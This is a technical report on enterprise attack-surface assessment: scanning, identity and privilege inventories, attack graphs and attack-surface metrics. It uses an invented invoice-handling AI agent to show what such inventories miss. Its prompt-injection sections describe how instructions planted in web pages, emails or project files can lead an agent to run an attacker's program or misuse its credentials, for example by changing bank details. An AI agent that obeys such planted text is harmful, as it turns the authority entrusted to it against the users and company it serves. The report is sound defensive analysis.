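# Attack-surface assessment for enterprise systems and what it misses for AI agents

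## Attack surfaces, AI agents and an example company

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an attacker can enter it, cause an effect on it or take data out of it. Examples include a login page, a forgotten test server that still answers requests from the internet, and the account of an employee who left last year. An attack-surface assessment lists and evaluates these points so that a company can close some and watch the rest. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action, and these don't fit neatly into the usual list.

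### What an ordinary assessment counts

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its online glossary defines an *attack surface* as every point on the edge of a system, component or environment at which attackers "can try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. Because attackers only have to be able to try, a point belongs to the surface even if an attack there would fail, so a well-defended login page counts. Attackers can also cause an effect without getting in, for example by flooding a server with requests until it stops answering.

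Definitions of "attack surface" vary. One definition collected in *attack surface definitions* is a list of features such as open sockets and running services, and some researchers have built formal measures on such lists. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on secure software, used a broader definition. Its archived draft *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf* counts an application's entry and exit points, the roles and entitlements of its users, and the sensitivity of its data. The draft also includes a question for code reviewers about whether a change opens new ports or accepts new inputs. A scan of the company's machines can answer the part about ports, but for agents the part about inputs is much harder to answer.

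A port is a way into or out of a computer. NIST's *port* entry includes connections for peripheral devices, but security assessors nearly always mean a network port. IEEE's *Ports (computers)* describes a network port as a 16-bit number that the operating system uses to route data to the right program. There are 65,536 such numbers. Cloudflare's *What is a computer port?* gives the example of email and web pages, which go to different ports even though both reach the machine over the same internet connection. A port is open, or listening, when a program waits there for others to connect. A program that only makes connections itself, such as a web browser, doesn't need a listening port.

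NIST's *digital identity* entry defines identity broadly as whatever uniquely describes a subject in a given context, and a note to one of the older definitions extends the term to subjects that are not people. An assessment uses a narrower unit, the account that a person or a program uses to authenticate, or prove who or what it is. An account that belongs to a program is a service account. An API token, a string of characters that a program presents when it calls another program, also counts as an identity here, although it is weak proof of who is presenting it. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents and their credentials, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that anyone who obtains a static key can use it.

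A privilege is a right that gives an identity access to something otherwise off limits. NIST's *privilege* entry also has a narrower sense, a special authorization for particular users to perform security-relevant operations, which is close to what people mean when they call an administrator's account "privileged". A clerk who can change the bank account to which a company pays its suppliers has a considerable privilege, but only in the broader sense.

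The usual enterprise assessment compiles one inventory of the company's machines and their open ports, its identities, and the privileges those identities hold. We call this the standard inventory.

### One cycle of an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or open a file by itself. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software, which equips the model with tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". Scaffolding is ordinary code that surrounds the model. A tool is a function that this code can run in response to the model's output, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or changing a record. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* calls this combination of model and scaffolding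 the leading way to build agents today.

An agent's behavior is discretionary because its next step depends on what the model produces, which depends on the text it has just received. A conventional payments program, by contrast, carries out the steps its programmers wrote, in the order they wrote them.

Suppose an employee asks an agent whether a supplier's latest invoice matches the order. The scaffolding first assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question, and descriptions of the available tools. The context does not yet include the invoice, so the model proposes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here a mailbox search) and supplies its arguments (here the supplier's name). At this point nothing has happened outside the agent.

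The scaffolding then runs the tool under a credential, meaning a password, key or token that belongs to some identity. The mail server checks that the credential is valid and that the identity may search this mailbox. It does not check why the model proposed the search, and it has no access to the text that led to it. The search returns the message with the invoice as text, the scaffolding adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. It may then propose to look up the order.

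*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against agents, describes the same loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. The loop repeats until the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. One request from an employee can therefore set off many tool calls, each of which brings in text that nobody had seen when the employee made the request.

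The tools need not come from the company that runs the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a consistent way for models and agents to discover and use external tools, data sources and services. The paper is a draft from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and consists largely of open questions, such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The centre is still soliciting comments, and now calls AI agents "SI agents", for Super Intelligence, on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

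### Instructions that arrive as content

After one cycle, the employee's question and the supplier's message are in the same context. The developer meant the question as an instruction and the message as material to work on, but the model gets both as text. Developers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions, mark certain passages as data, or try to detect attacks. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes all of these as attempts to lay a distinction between instruction and data over a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

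Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find popular software projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's introductory file with instructions for the AI to download and run a program. If the assistant picks that project and treats the line as part of its task, it runs the attacker's program on the user's machine.

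The attacker in this example never contacts the assistant and has no account on it. The user was not careless and may never learn that the file contained such a line. Researchers have compromised real agents end to end this way. NIST therefore classes indirect prompt injection among the novel risks that come from the model inside an agent, and separates these from the flaws in authentication or memory management that agents share with other software.

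### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX.

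The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no right of his own to write to the billing file, and nobody had stolen a password. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence's authority when it wrote statistics and the user's when it wrote debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which applied. A program is a confused deputy when somebody who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for him.

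Hardy's account of when the fault arose shows why an inventory can miss it. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody added the licence. To discover this, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A list of programs and permissions would have accurately shown that the compiler could write in its own directory, which looked harmless.

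The obvious patches were not enough. A rule rejecting the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

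The NCSC suggests that developers think of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The comparison fits well because an agent acts under a credential that the company gave it, while some of the text that shapes its actions comes from people to whom the company would never give that credential. The remedy transfers less well. The compiler's programmers knew on whose behalf the compiler made each write, and needed only a way to specify it. An agent's model produces each tool call from the whole context, and often there is no line of code where a programmer could attach the right authority to the call.

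### The invoice agent

This report uses the example of an invented company whose finance department runs an AI agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The numbers are round to make counting easy.

When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks for the matching order in the supplier portal, and checks the supplier's details against the supplier database. It looks up the company's payment rules in the staff wiki and sometimes reads a web page, for instance to confirm a supplier's address. If a supplier changes banks, the agent can update the supplier's record. The agent therefore has five content sources, or places from which text enters its context, and the people who can write to them differ considerably from source to source.

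| Content source | People who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Public mailbox | Anyone |
| Supplier portal | Holders of 400 supplier accounts |
| Web pages | Anyone |
| Staff wiki | 900 staff |
| Supplier database | 12 finance staff |

The agent can also send email to any address, fetch any web address, and change a supplier's bank details. Each of these is a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes a record, spends money, runs code or sends data to someone. Changing bank details is the clearest example, because the next payment to that supplier goes to the account listed in the record. Fetching a web address can send data out even though it looks like reading, because the request goes to whoever runs the site and the address can contain text the agent has picked up elsewhere. The web tool is therefore an exit channel, like email, meaning a permitted action that can carry data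 to someone outside the company.

By conventional measures, the agent is in good order. It runs under one service account, which has no administrator rights. It opens no port because it makes all its connections itself, for example when it checks the mail server for new messages. Its software has no known flaws. It also avoids some of the practices that NIST's identity specialists criticise in early deployments, where employees lend agents their own passwords or let them run under a local user's account with access to everything that user can reach. Many real agents will be less secure. The example is deliberately well configured so that an attack on it needs no open port, administrator's password or unpatched bug.

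Anyone can write to the public mailbox without an account at the company, and the agent that reads the messages has access to the suppliers' bank details. What does the standard inventory record about this agent, and what can an outsider make it do?

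## How the standard inventory of ports, identities and privileges is made

An assessor adds the invoice agent to the standard inventory using the same eight-step procedure as for any other program. Most steps use the output of earlier ones, so if the assessor doesn't find a server in the second step, the port scan in the third step won't cover it.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Contracts, network plans, list of departments | Address ranges, domains, cloud accounts and directories to examine |
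| Discover assets | The scope | Hosts, domain names and cloud resources |
| Scan ports | Hosts | Open ports and the service behind each |
| Match versions | Services and installed software | Known vulnerabilities on each host |
| List accounts | Directories, staff records, accounts on single machines | Human and machine identities, with owners |
| Resolve permissions | Identities, groups and grants | Effective permissions of each identity |
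| Join into attack paths | Hosts, vulnerabilities and permissions | Routes from a starting point to a valuable target |
| Report and repeat | All findings | Owners, deadlines and a date for the next round |

Companies rarely publish how well their inventories match their networks, but US federal agencies face an independent security evaluation every year under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), and many of the results are public. The most useful counts come from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), because its Office of Inspector General (OIG) sends teams to scan the networks of individual hospitals and compare the results with the department's own. According to VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Saginaw Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026), the teams typically go to sites that the annual audit had not covered or that had done badly before.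 Their counts therefore show how large a gap can become at one site, but are little evidence of how common such gaps are.

### Scope and discovery

The later steps can find only what the scope includes. *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022), a binding rule for US civilian agencies from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers every lasting device with an internet protocol (IP) address that other machines can reach over the network. This includes printers, laptops and virtual machines in the cloud. The directive excludes containers, which are isolated packages that may run a program for only a few minutes, and software that a third party runs as an online service. These exclusions make sense for a weekly scan, because a container may be gone before the next scan and an agency has no control over its supplier's machines. But a company that used only this scope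 would leave out much of the software its staff use every day.

To discover systems from the inside, the assessor can probe every address in a range, watch network traffic, search logs, or query a cloud provider's API for a list of what the company has running. Discovery from the outside starts with the company's registered domain names. The assessor looks up the addresses they point to, searches public logs of the certificates that secure websites, and probes the results from the internet. Outside discovery is good at finding forgotten test servers, but machines behind a firewall are visible only from the inside.

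Probing every address works for IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, where a large company might have 65,536 addresses. In IPv6, the newer version, a single ordinary subnet has 2^64 addresses, and trying a million a second would take a scanner more than 500,000 years. CISA's directive therefore requires agencies to cover all their IPv4 space every time, but leaves them to find IPv6 devices by other means, such as logs.

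Discovery usually fails because part of the network is missing from the scanner's list of targets. At VA's medical center in Alexandria, inspectors reviewed the network's segments, including some that nobody had reported to them for scanning, and found 872 devices that VA had not accounted for (Government Executive, 2022). Staff at Saginaw had also left some segments unscanned.

In other cases, a device is found but is still missing from the inventory. Nextgov's *Over Half of Operating Systems at VA Medical Center in Texas* (2022) reports that VA identified 1,568 devices at its Harlingen center and inspectors identified 1,544, but the system VA used to prepare its security plans listed only 942. The first two counts nearly agree, so the scanners were working, but about 600 of the devices were not recorded in the planning system. Healthcare Innovation's *VA Gets 11 Cybersecurity Recommendations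 After Arizona Audit* reports that inspectors in Arizona found almost twice as many devices on the network as were listed in the same tracking system.

The newer, department-wide figure in VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) looks better. The audit found that VA had assigned roughly 95% of its network to a system boundary, which ties each component to the system it supports. Many of the components in the remaining 5% were servers with important or critical functions, so the gap matters more than its size suggests. VA rejected the recommendation on inventories, saying that its processes were robust and that no systemic deficiencies had been demonstrated. The accounting firm that did the audit replied that several of the measures VA cited were not yet in place, or lacked evidence, in the year under review.

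### How a port scan works

On each host, the scanner tries one port number after another. Most services use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which two programs exchange three messages before sending data. The scanner sends the first message, a request to connect called a SYN, and waits for the reply.

If a program is listening on the port, the host accepts the request with a SYN-ACK, and the scanner records the port as open. If no program is listening, the host normally sends a reset, and the scanner records the port as closed. If nothing comes back, or a device along the way returns an error message, a firewall has probably discarded the request. The scanner then records the port as filtered, usually after trying again in case the first message was lost.

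A closed port still proves that there is a machine at the address, but if a port is filtered, the scanner can't determine whether a program is listening behind the firewall. The result also depends on where the scan is run from. A database port that is filtered from the internet may well be open from the office network, which is a reason to scan from both.

The User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which carries most domain name lookups, has no opening handshake. An open UDP port may send no reply because the program behind it does not recognize the probe, and a filtered port also sends no reply. Nmap, a widely used free scanner, reports this result as "open|filtered".

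To identify the service on each open port, the scanner connects and reads the greeting the program sends, or sends test messages and compares the replies with a library of known ones. The port number alone is weak evidence, since an administrator can run a web server on any port. The usual failure of this step is to miss a service that somebody moved to an uncommon port. Scanning every TCP port on 1,000 hosts takes more than 65 million probes, so by default Nmap tries only the 1,000 most common ports on each host.

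### Known vulnerabilities

The scanner next compares the name and version of each program with a database of published flaws. If a flaw affects versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a mail server and the host runs 2.3, the scanner reports a match, usually with a severity score.

Some suppliers repair an old version of a program without changing its number, so a scanner that relies on the number raises a false alarm. Other programs don't reveal their version over the network, so the scanner can miss real flaws. A credentialed scan avoids much of this because the scanner logs in to the host and reads the list of installed software. Wherever the technology allows, CISA's directive requires managed computers and network devices to have either credentialed scans or a small program on the device that does the same job.

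Two teams with the same scanner can get different results. VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the St. Cloud VA Medical Center* (2023) reported 24 critical vulnerabilities that VA's technology office had not detected using the same tools as the inspectors. Healthcare Innovation's *Audit Finds IT Security Deficiencies at Texas VA Health Center* reported that inspectors found six high-risk vulnerabilities on 32% of the computers at a Texas center. These vulnerabilities were detectable but absent from earlier scan results. A scanner's results also depend on which machines it reaches, when it runs and whether it can log in. At Saginaw, several servers deviated from VA's approved settings, and the inspectors traced this to managers who had never requested the scans that would have revealed it.

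Even a perfect scan finds only published flaws in particular product versions. It misses mistakes in how a company has combined two sound programs, because the database has no entry for them.

### Accounts and their owners

The main source for people's identities is usually a directory, a central database of accounts, groups and computers. Large companies commonly use Microsoft's Active Directory. The assessor compares the directory with the personnel department's list of current staff and reports any account with no matching person as a finding.

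Machine accounts are harder to inventory because no personnel list exists for them. They may sit in the directory, on a single server, inside a database or with a cloud provider, and an API token may exist only in the configuration file of the program that uses it. The assessor needs each account's owner, purpose and last login date. An unregistered program, including an AI agent that an employee set up alone, may have none of these on record.

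Accounts tend to stay active after they are no longer needed. The auditors of VA's 2025 program found that VA had not promptly disabled the accounts of many users who had left, and that its procedures for reviewing ordinary and privileged accounts were weak. They noted that such reviews are labour-intensive and need help from outside the technology office, since the people who run a network seldom know which employees still need which databases. The inspectors at Saginaw also found poor control over access to certain privileged accounts.

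### What an account can really do

Companies rarely give rights to accounts one by one. They put accounts into groups, give rights to the groups, and often put groups inside other groups. The assessor therefore cannot tell what an account can do from the lists of accounts and grants alone, and has to follow all of these connections to find the account's effective permissions.

Take an account called report-job, which belongs to a program that compiles monthly figures. The company's records contain three relevant lists.

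| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Groups to which report-job belongs directly | Reporting |
| Direct members of the group Server Support | Four technicians and the group Reporting |
| Administrators of the payroll server | One named employee and the group Server Support |

Years ago, somebody added the Reporting group to the Server Support group so that the monthly figures could include disk usage. Server Support has administrator rights on the payroll server, so the account report-job, which belongs to Reporting, has them too. The program that compiles the monthly figures uses this account and can therefore read and change everybody's salary. Nobody would notice this from one list, because the account's own record contains only Reporting, which looks harmless, and the server's list of administrators doesn't include the account.

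The calculation is simple to write down. Let G(a) be the set that contains account *a*, every group to which it belongs, every group to which those groups belong, and so on until no new group appears. Let P(x) be the rights that administrators have granted directly to *x*. The effective permissions of *a* are then

E(a) = the union of P(x) over all x in G(a).

For report-job, G(a) contains the account itself, Reporting and Server Support, and the administrator right comes from Server Support. In real systems, a rule may also deny a right that a group would otherwise grant, a folder may inherit rights from the folder above it, and one identity may have permission to act on behalf of another. Tools often resolve all of this correctly but only within one system, so their results can omit a directory group that grants rights in a separate cloud service.

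An account may also have effective permissions it does not need. To find unused permissions, an assessor has to compare E(a) with several months of logs of the account's activity, and those logs may not exist. The 2025 audit found that VA's monitoring tools did not collect data from all critical systems. It also found excessive permissions in several places but did not say how many, and such counts are harder to obtain than counts of missing devices. VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Spokane Healthcare System in Washington* (2026) found, for example, that volunteers and scheduling clerks could open a screen of unredacted personal data that they did not need.

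### Attack graphs

An account's effective permissions do not include what its user could do after taking over somebody else's account. Attackers often move from one machine or account to the next this way. An attack graph represents these moves. Its nodes are situations, such as "the attacker controls this laptop", and its links are the steps from one situation to another.

Oleg Sheyner, Joshua Haines and colleagues showed how to produce such graphs automatically in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002). They described a network by which hosts could reach each other, which flaws each had and what the attacker already controlled, and they described each possible attack by its preconditions and effects. They then stated a security goal, such as that the attacker never gains full control of a certain host, and ran a model checker, a program that explores every situation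 that can follow from the starting one. Their checker collected every violation of the goal instead of stopping at the first, as model checkers normally do, so every successful attack in the model appeared as a path through the graph. A defender can also use the graph to look for the smallest set of attacks to block so that no path remains, although finding the exact minimum quickly becomes impractical.

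The method scaled poorly. A network described by *n* yes-or-no facts can have up to 2^n situations, and an example with a handful of hosts produced a graph of almost 6,000 nodes. Xinming Ou, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel avoided this in *MulVAL* (2005) by working with separate facts instead of whole situations. They wrote the attacker's options as logical rules. One rule is roughly that if a host runs a flawed program on a port the attacker can reach, the attacker can run code on the host with that program's rights. A reasoning engine applies the rules to the output of ordinary scanners until nothing new follows. The rules only add to what the attacker can do, so the engine has to derive each fact just once, and the analysis took seconds for networks of thousands of machines.

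Both systems dealt largely with software flaws. In *Heat-ray* (2009), John Dunagan, Alice Zheng and Daniel Simon studied attacks that need almost none. In an "identity snowball attack", the attacker breaks into one computer, uses the rights of whoever is logged in there to reach other computers, and then does the same with the people logged in to those. Their system proposed security configuration changes that would cut many such routes at once, and learned from administrators' reactions which changes were acceptable. They reported that, in an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines, it let administrators reduce by 96% the number of machines from which someone could launch a large attack of this kind.

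BloodHound, a free tool that Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released in 2016, brought the idea into everyday use. It collects accounts, groups and computers from Active Directory and draws a link wherever one gives control over another, such as when an account belongs to a group, a group administers a computer, or a user is logged in to a computer. Attackers and defenders both use it to find the shortest path from any account to the most powerful group in the directory.

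Suppose one of the four technicians in Server Support logs in to a clerk's laptop to repair it. An attacker who already controls the laptop may be able to capture the technician's credentials. The path then runs from the laptop to the technician, to Server Support, and to the payroll server. Every link is a legitimate permission or an ordinary login, and removing any one of them closes this path.

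Logins change by the hour, so a graph from last week may omit a link that matters today. More fundamentally, a graph contains only the kinds of link that someone has written a rule or collector to find. Before Heat-ray and similar work, an analyst could have had a complete graph of software flaws that didn't include the technician's login.

### Reporting, repeating and the official intervals

The assessor's report gives each finding an owner and a deadline, but many findings stay open anyway. At Spokane, staff did not always write the required plan of action for vulnerabilities that had passed VA's 60-day limit, and of the 23 recommendations in the department's 2024 audit, 21 repeated earlier ones. Other organizations also leave known flaws open. According to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability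 patching in a new way*, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

The inventory also goes stale, often because staff must enter changes by hand. At the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), NCUA OIG's *National Credit Union Administration Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Audit* (2026) found 418 devices in use that belonged to no named person and had only a vague location such as "Virginia", though it still rated the agency's security program effective overall. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) found thousands of records at the US National Archives with no asset tag, user or location, and former employees still listed as holders of equipment. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory*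 (2026) reported that 677 laptops sat in storage at the Federal Reserve Board for eight months before staff entered them in the inventory. Stored laptops add little to the attack surface, but an organization that can lose track of 677 of them can also lose track of service accounts, which have no physical form.

Official requirements specify how often to repeat the inventory, and they differ widely. The CIS Controls, a list of recommended safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are voluntary for most companies. Under version 8.1 (2024), companies should run a discovery tool daily and scan for vulnerabilities externally every month and internally every quarter. They should also check every quarter that all active accounts are authorized, and disable accounts after 45 days without use.

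In NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of controls that federal agencies use, CM-8 requires an accurate inventory of system components, RA-5 covers vulnerability scanning, AC-2 covers account management, and AC-6 covers least privilege, the principle that an identity should have only the rights its task requires. The catalogue mostly lets each organization decide how often to do this work, so one agency can satisfy the wording of RA-5 with a scanning schedule that another would consider far too slow.

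CISA's Directive 23-01 fixes the schedule for civilian agencies. Since April 2023, they have had to run automated asset discovery every 7 days and start a vulnerability scan of everything they find every 14 days. If scanning the whole agency takes longer than 14 days, the next scan must still start on time. Agencies must also be able to start an additional search within 72 hours of a request from CISA.

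Directive 23-01 appears to be still in force. CISA issued a new directive, 26-04, in June 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* lists only two older directives, both on patching, as revoked. CISA's announcement (2026) mentions the same two and not 23-01. The new directive adds to the inventory requirements by giving agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to begin continuously identifying and labelling every asset that outsiders can reach. Agencies must also confirm their exposed addresses and domain names to CISA every quarter. A February directive requires an inventory of devices at the edge of the network that no longer get security updates, according to *CISA Directive Seeks to Address Security Risks From Unsupported Edge Devices* (Edwards, 2026).

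All these intervals suit things that change over days or weeks, such as servers, software versions and staff. None of the three sets of requirements covers how often the text in a mailbox changes.

### The entries for the invoice agent

Suppose the invented company carries out all eight steps correctly. The agent runs on an application server already in the inventory, under a service account whose registered owner is the finance department, and the assessor's entries are short.

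| Part of the inventory | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Hosts | Existing application server, no addition |
| Ports | No new open port |
| Known vulnerabilities | None |
| Identities | One service account, owned by finance |
| Privileges | Seven grants, no administrator rights |

The seven grants allow the account to read the public mailbox, the supplier portal, the staff wiki and supplier records; send email; change suppliers' bank details; and fetch web addresses. Each grant is for something the finance department wants the agent to do, and comparing the grants with the logs would show that all seven are in use.

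An attack graph also shows that whoever administers the application server can probably obtain the agent's credential and then change a supplier's bank details, so the company should keep that group of administrators small. The graph contains no path from the internet through the agent to the bank details. The inventory lists the right to read the public mailbox as an ordinary read permission and does not record who can write the messages.

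## How an inventory is turned into a score

The invoice agent adds only a few lines to an inventory that may have thousands of entries. A list that long doesn't show whether a company is more exposed than it was last year, or which entry to deal with first, so assessors turn lists into scores. Some scores count the ways into a system, whether or not anyone has found a flaw there, and others rate known flaws one at a time, but the invoice agent barely affects either kind.

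### Howard's quotient

Early in 2003, Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 Windows features that were likely to give attackers an opportunity, such as open sockets and enabled guest accounts. He used them to calculate a Relative Attack Surface Quotient for several versions of Windows. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) added three more features and set out the theory behind the calculation.

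The score counts the features that attackers are especially likely to use on a running machine in a specific configuration. It lies between two familiar measures. A count of the bugs in a program's code leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives harmless bugs the same weight as disastrous ones. A count of how often a product appears in security bulletins doesn't reflect how the owner of a particular machine has set it up.

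The 20 features fall into four groups, and each instance of a feature has a weight.

| Group | Examples of features and weights |
|---|---|
| Channels | Open socket 1.0; named pipe 0.8 |
| Process targets | Service 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
| Data targets | Enabled account 0.7, plus 0.9 if it is in the administrators' group; file that everybody can fully control 0.7 |
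| Process enablers | 1.0 for each application that runs a given kind of script |

A socket is a program's end of a network connection, and an open socket is roughly what a port scan reports as an open port. Named pipes, which programs use to exchange data, have a lower weight than sockets because outsiders generally can't reach them over the internet. Process targets are programs that an attacker might take over, and data targets are stored items such as accounts and files. Process enablers are programs that aid an attack. Howard and his co-authors considered only two, the Internet Explorer browser and the Outlook Express mail program.

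The quotient is the sum of the weights of every instance:

quotient = channels + process targets + data targets + process enablers

A hypothetical server has three open sockets, four services and five accounts. Two of the services run by default, one of those two runs as administrator, and one account is in the administrators' group. The sockets contribute 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, the services 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 4.1, and the accounts 5 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 4.4. If the server has none of the other weighted features, its quotient is the sum, 11.5.

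To check the method, Howard and colleagues measured two Windows systems before and after applying Microsoft's security checklists for its IIS web server. The quotient fell by about a third on Windows NT 4.0 with IIS, from 598.3 to 395.4, and by about a tenth on Windows 2000, from 342.2 to 305.1.

The quotient was almost certain to fall, because administrators who follow the checklists disable services and remove unnecessary accounts, both of which the quotient counts. Better evidence comes from Code Red, a worm that attacked IIS but did not affect machines in the locked-down configurations. This supports the general idea that fewer exposed features mean fewer successful attacks, but one worm can't show whether 0.9 is the right weight for a service that runs as administrator.

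### Warnings about the total

Howard and his co-authors warned readers not to make too much of a single total, and considered it more precise to say, for example, that one system runs fewer services by default. Adding sockets to accounts is like adding different units. Suppose one system has ten instances of one feature and none of another, while a second system has the reverse. If the weights are equal, the totals are too, although the two systems offer attackers quite different opportunities.

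The quotient also describes a machine only as it is configured at the time of measurement. A system with a low score may have more features turned off at first, and its owner may turn them on later. The authors thought it would be "a big mistake" to compare a score for Windows with one for Linux, since the relevant features and threats differ.

The four separate sums also lose the connections between features. An attacker who takes over a service through its open socket gains much more if the service runs as administrator. The quotient includes a weight for the socket and a weight for the service running as administrator, but not whether that service opened that socket. This omission is serious for agents because much of the danger comes from the connection between what an agent reads and what it can do.

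### The invoice agent by the 2003 weights

Suppose the company installs the invoice agent on the invented server. This is only an illustration, since Howard chose his weights for Windows features two decades before companies ran such agents. The agent counts as one ordinary service (0.4) and one ordinary account (0.7), so it raises the quotient by 1.1, from 11.5 to 12.6. One more open socket would have raised it by 1.0. If the agent's service runs by default, that adds another 0.8, bringing the agent's total to 1.9.

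The score would stay the same if the company took away the agent's right to change bank details or closed the public mailbox to everyone except staff. Yet either change would make the agent much less useful to an outside attacker.

The company could even offset the agent's effect on the quotient by closing an unneeded port. The quotient would then be 11.6, almost the same as before, although anyone who can send an email can now put text in front of a program that changes suppliers' bank details. Reporting each feature separately, as the paper advises, would avoid the false impression that nothing had changed. The report would show one more service, one more account and one fewer socket, but it still wouldn't show what the service reads.

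### Entry points, exit points and stored data

Howard's method depended on his knowledge of Windows and was hard for others to repeat. Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, as they describe in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011). They compiled 14 features from public vulnerability bulletins but found no systematic way to choose weights, so they counted the features without weighting them. They then developed a metric that does not rely on a history of attacks.

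Their metric starts with how data moves into and out of a system. A method, meaning a function in the program's code, is an entry point if it receives data from outside the system and an exit point if it sends data out. Entry points can be direct or indirect. If a web server's login method receives a password and passes it to an authentication method, the login method is a direct entry point and the authentication method is an indirect one.

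Attackers also need channels, such as sockets, to connect to a system. Finally, they can use untrusted data items, meaning stored items such as files, cookies and database records that both the attacker and the system can use. An attacker may write to a file that the system reads a week later, without ever connecting to the system. The attack surface is then

(M, C, I),

where M stands for the entry and exit points, C for the channels and I for the untrusted data items.

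To measure the surface, an analyst gives every item in these sets a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Each item's contribution is its damage potential divided by effort. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do with the item, and effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use it. For a method, the analyst estimates damage from the privilege the method runs with. In the published examples, a method that runs as root (the Unix administrator) has a damage value of 5. If anybody can call it without logging in, the effort is 1 and the contribution is 5 ÷ 1 = 5. If only logged-in users can call it, the effort is 3 and the contribution is about 1.67. The analyst adds the contributions within each set and reports the three totals separately.

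Manadhata and Wing also proved that, all else equal, adding entry points, channels or data items to a system enlarges the set of potential attacks. The proof defines a potential attack broadly enough to include any sequence of events in which the system takes in or sends out data, even ordinary use. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep the surface small, but it doesn't predict how many attacks will succeed.

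### Two pairs of servers

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the metric to two pairs of free server programs: Courier-IMAP and Cyrus, which let people read email stored on a server, and ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which transfer files. They found the direct entry points by searching the code for methods that call standard input functions, and the channels and stored data by watching the programs run.

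| Program | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier-IMAP | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

A lower score is better. Cyrus scored better than Courier on methods and data but worse on channels, so the choice between them depends on which of these worries the buyer most. ProFTPD scored better than Wu-FTPD on methods, slightly worse on data and the same on channels. Two of the printed totals contain errors. The researchers' counts and weights give 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's, but neither correction changes the order.

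The numbers chosen for privilege and access-right levels matter more than the slips. Manadhata and colleagues recalculated the method totals with different gaps between successive levels. With a gap of 2 for privilege and 17 for access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, so the order reversed. The email servers kept their order under almost all the values tried because Courier had many more entry and exit points. An analyst can therefore trust a large difference in counts more than a small difference in weighted totals.

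*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, an earlier paper by Manadhata, Wing and colleagues, compared the method totals with published vulnerability reports. MITRE's database had four reports for Wu-FTPD and two for ProFTPD, and SecurityFocus had seven and three. Wu-FTPD had more reports in both, which agrees with the metric, but two programs are very little evidence, and the number of reports also depends on how hard people have looked.

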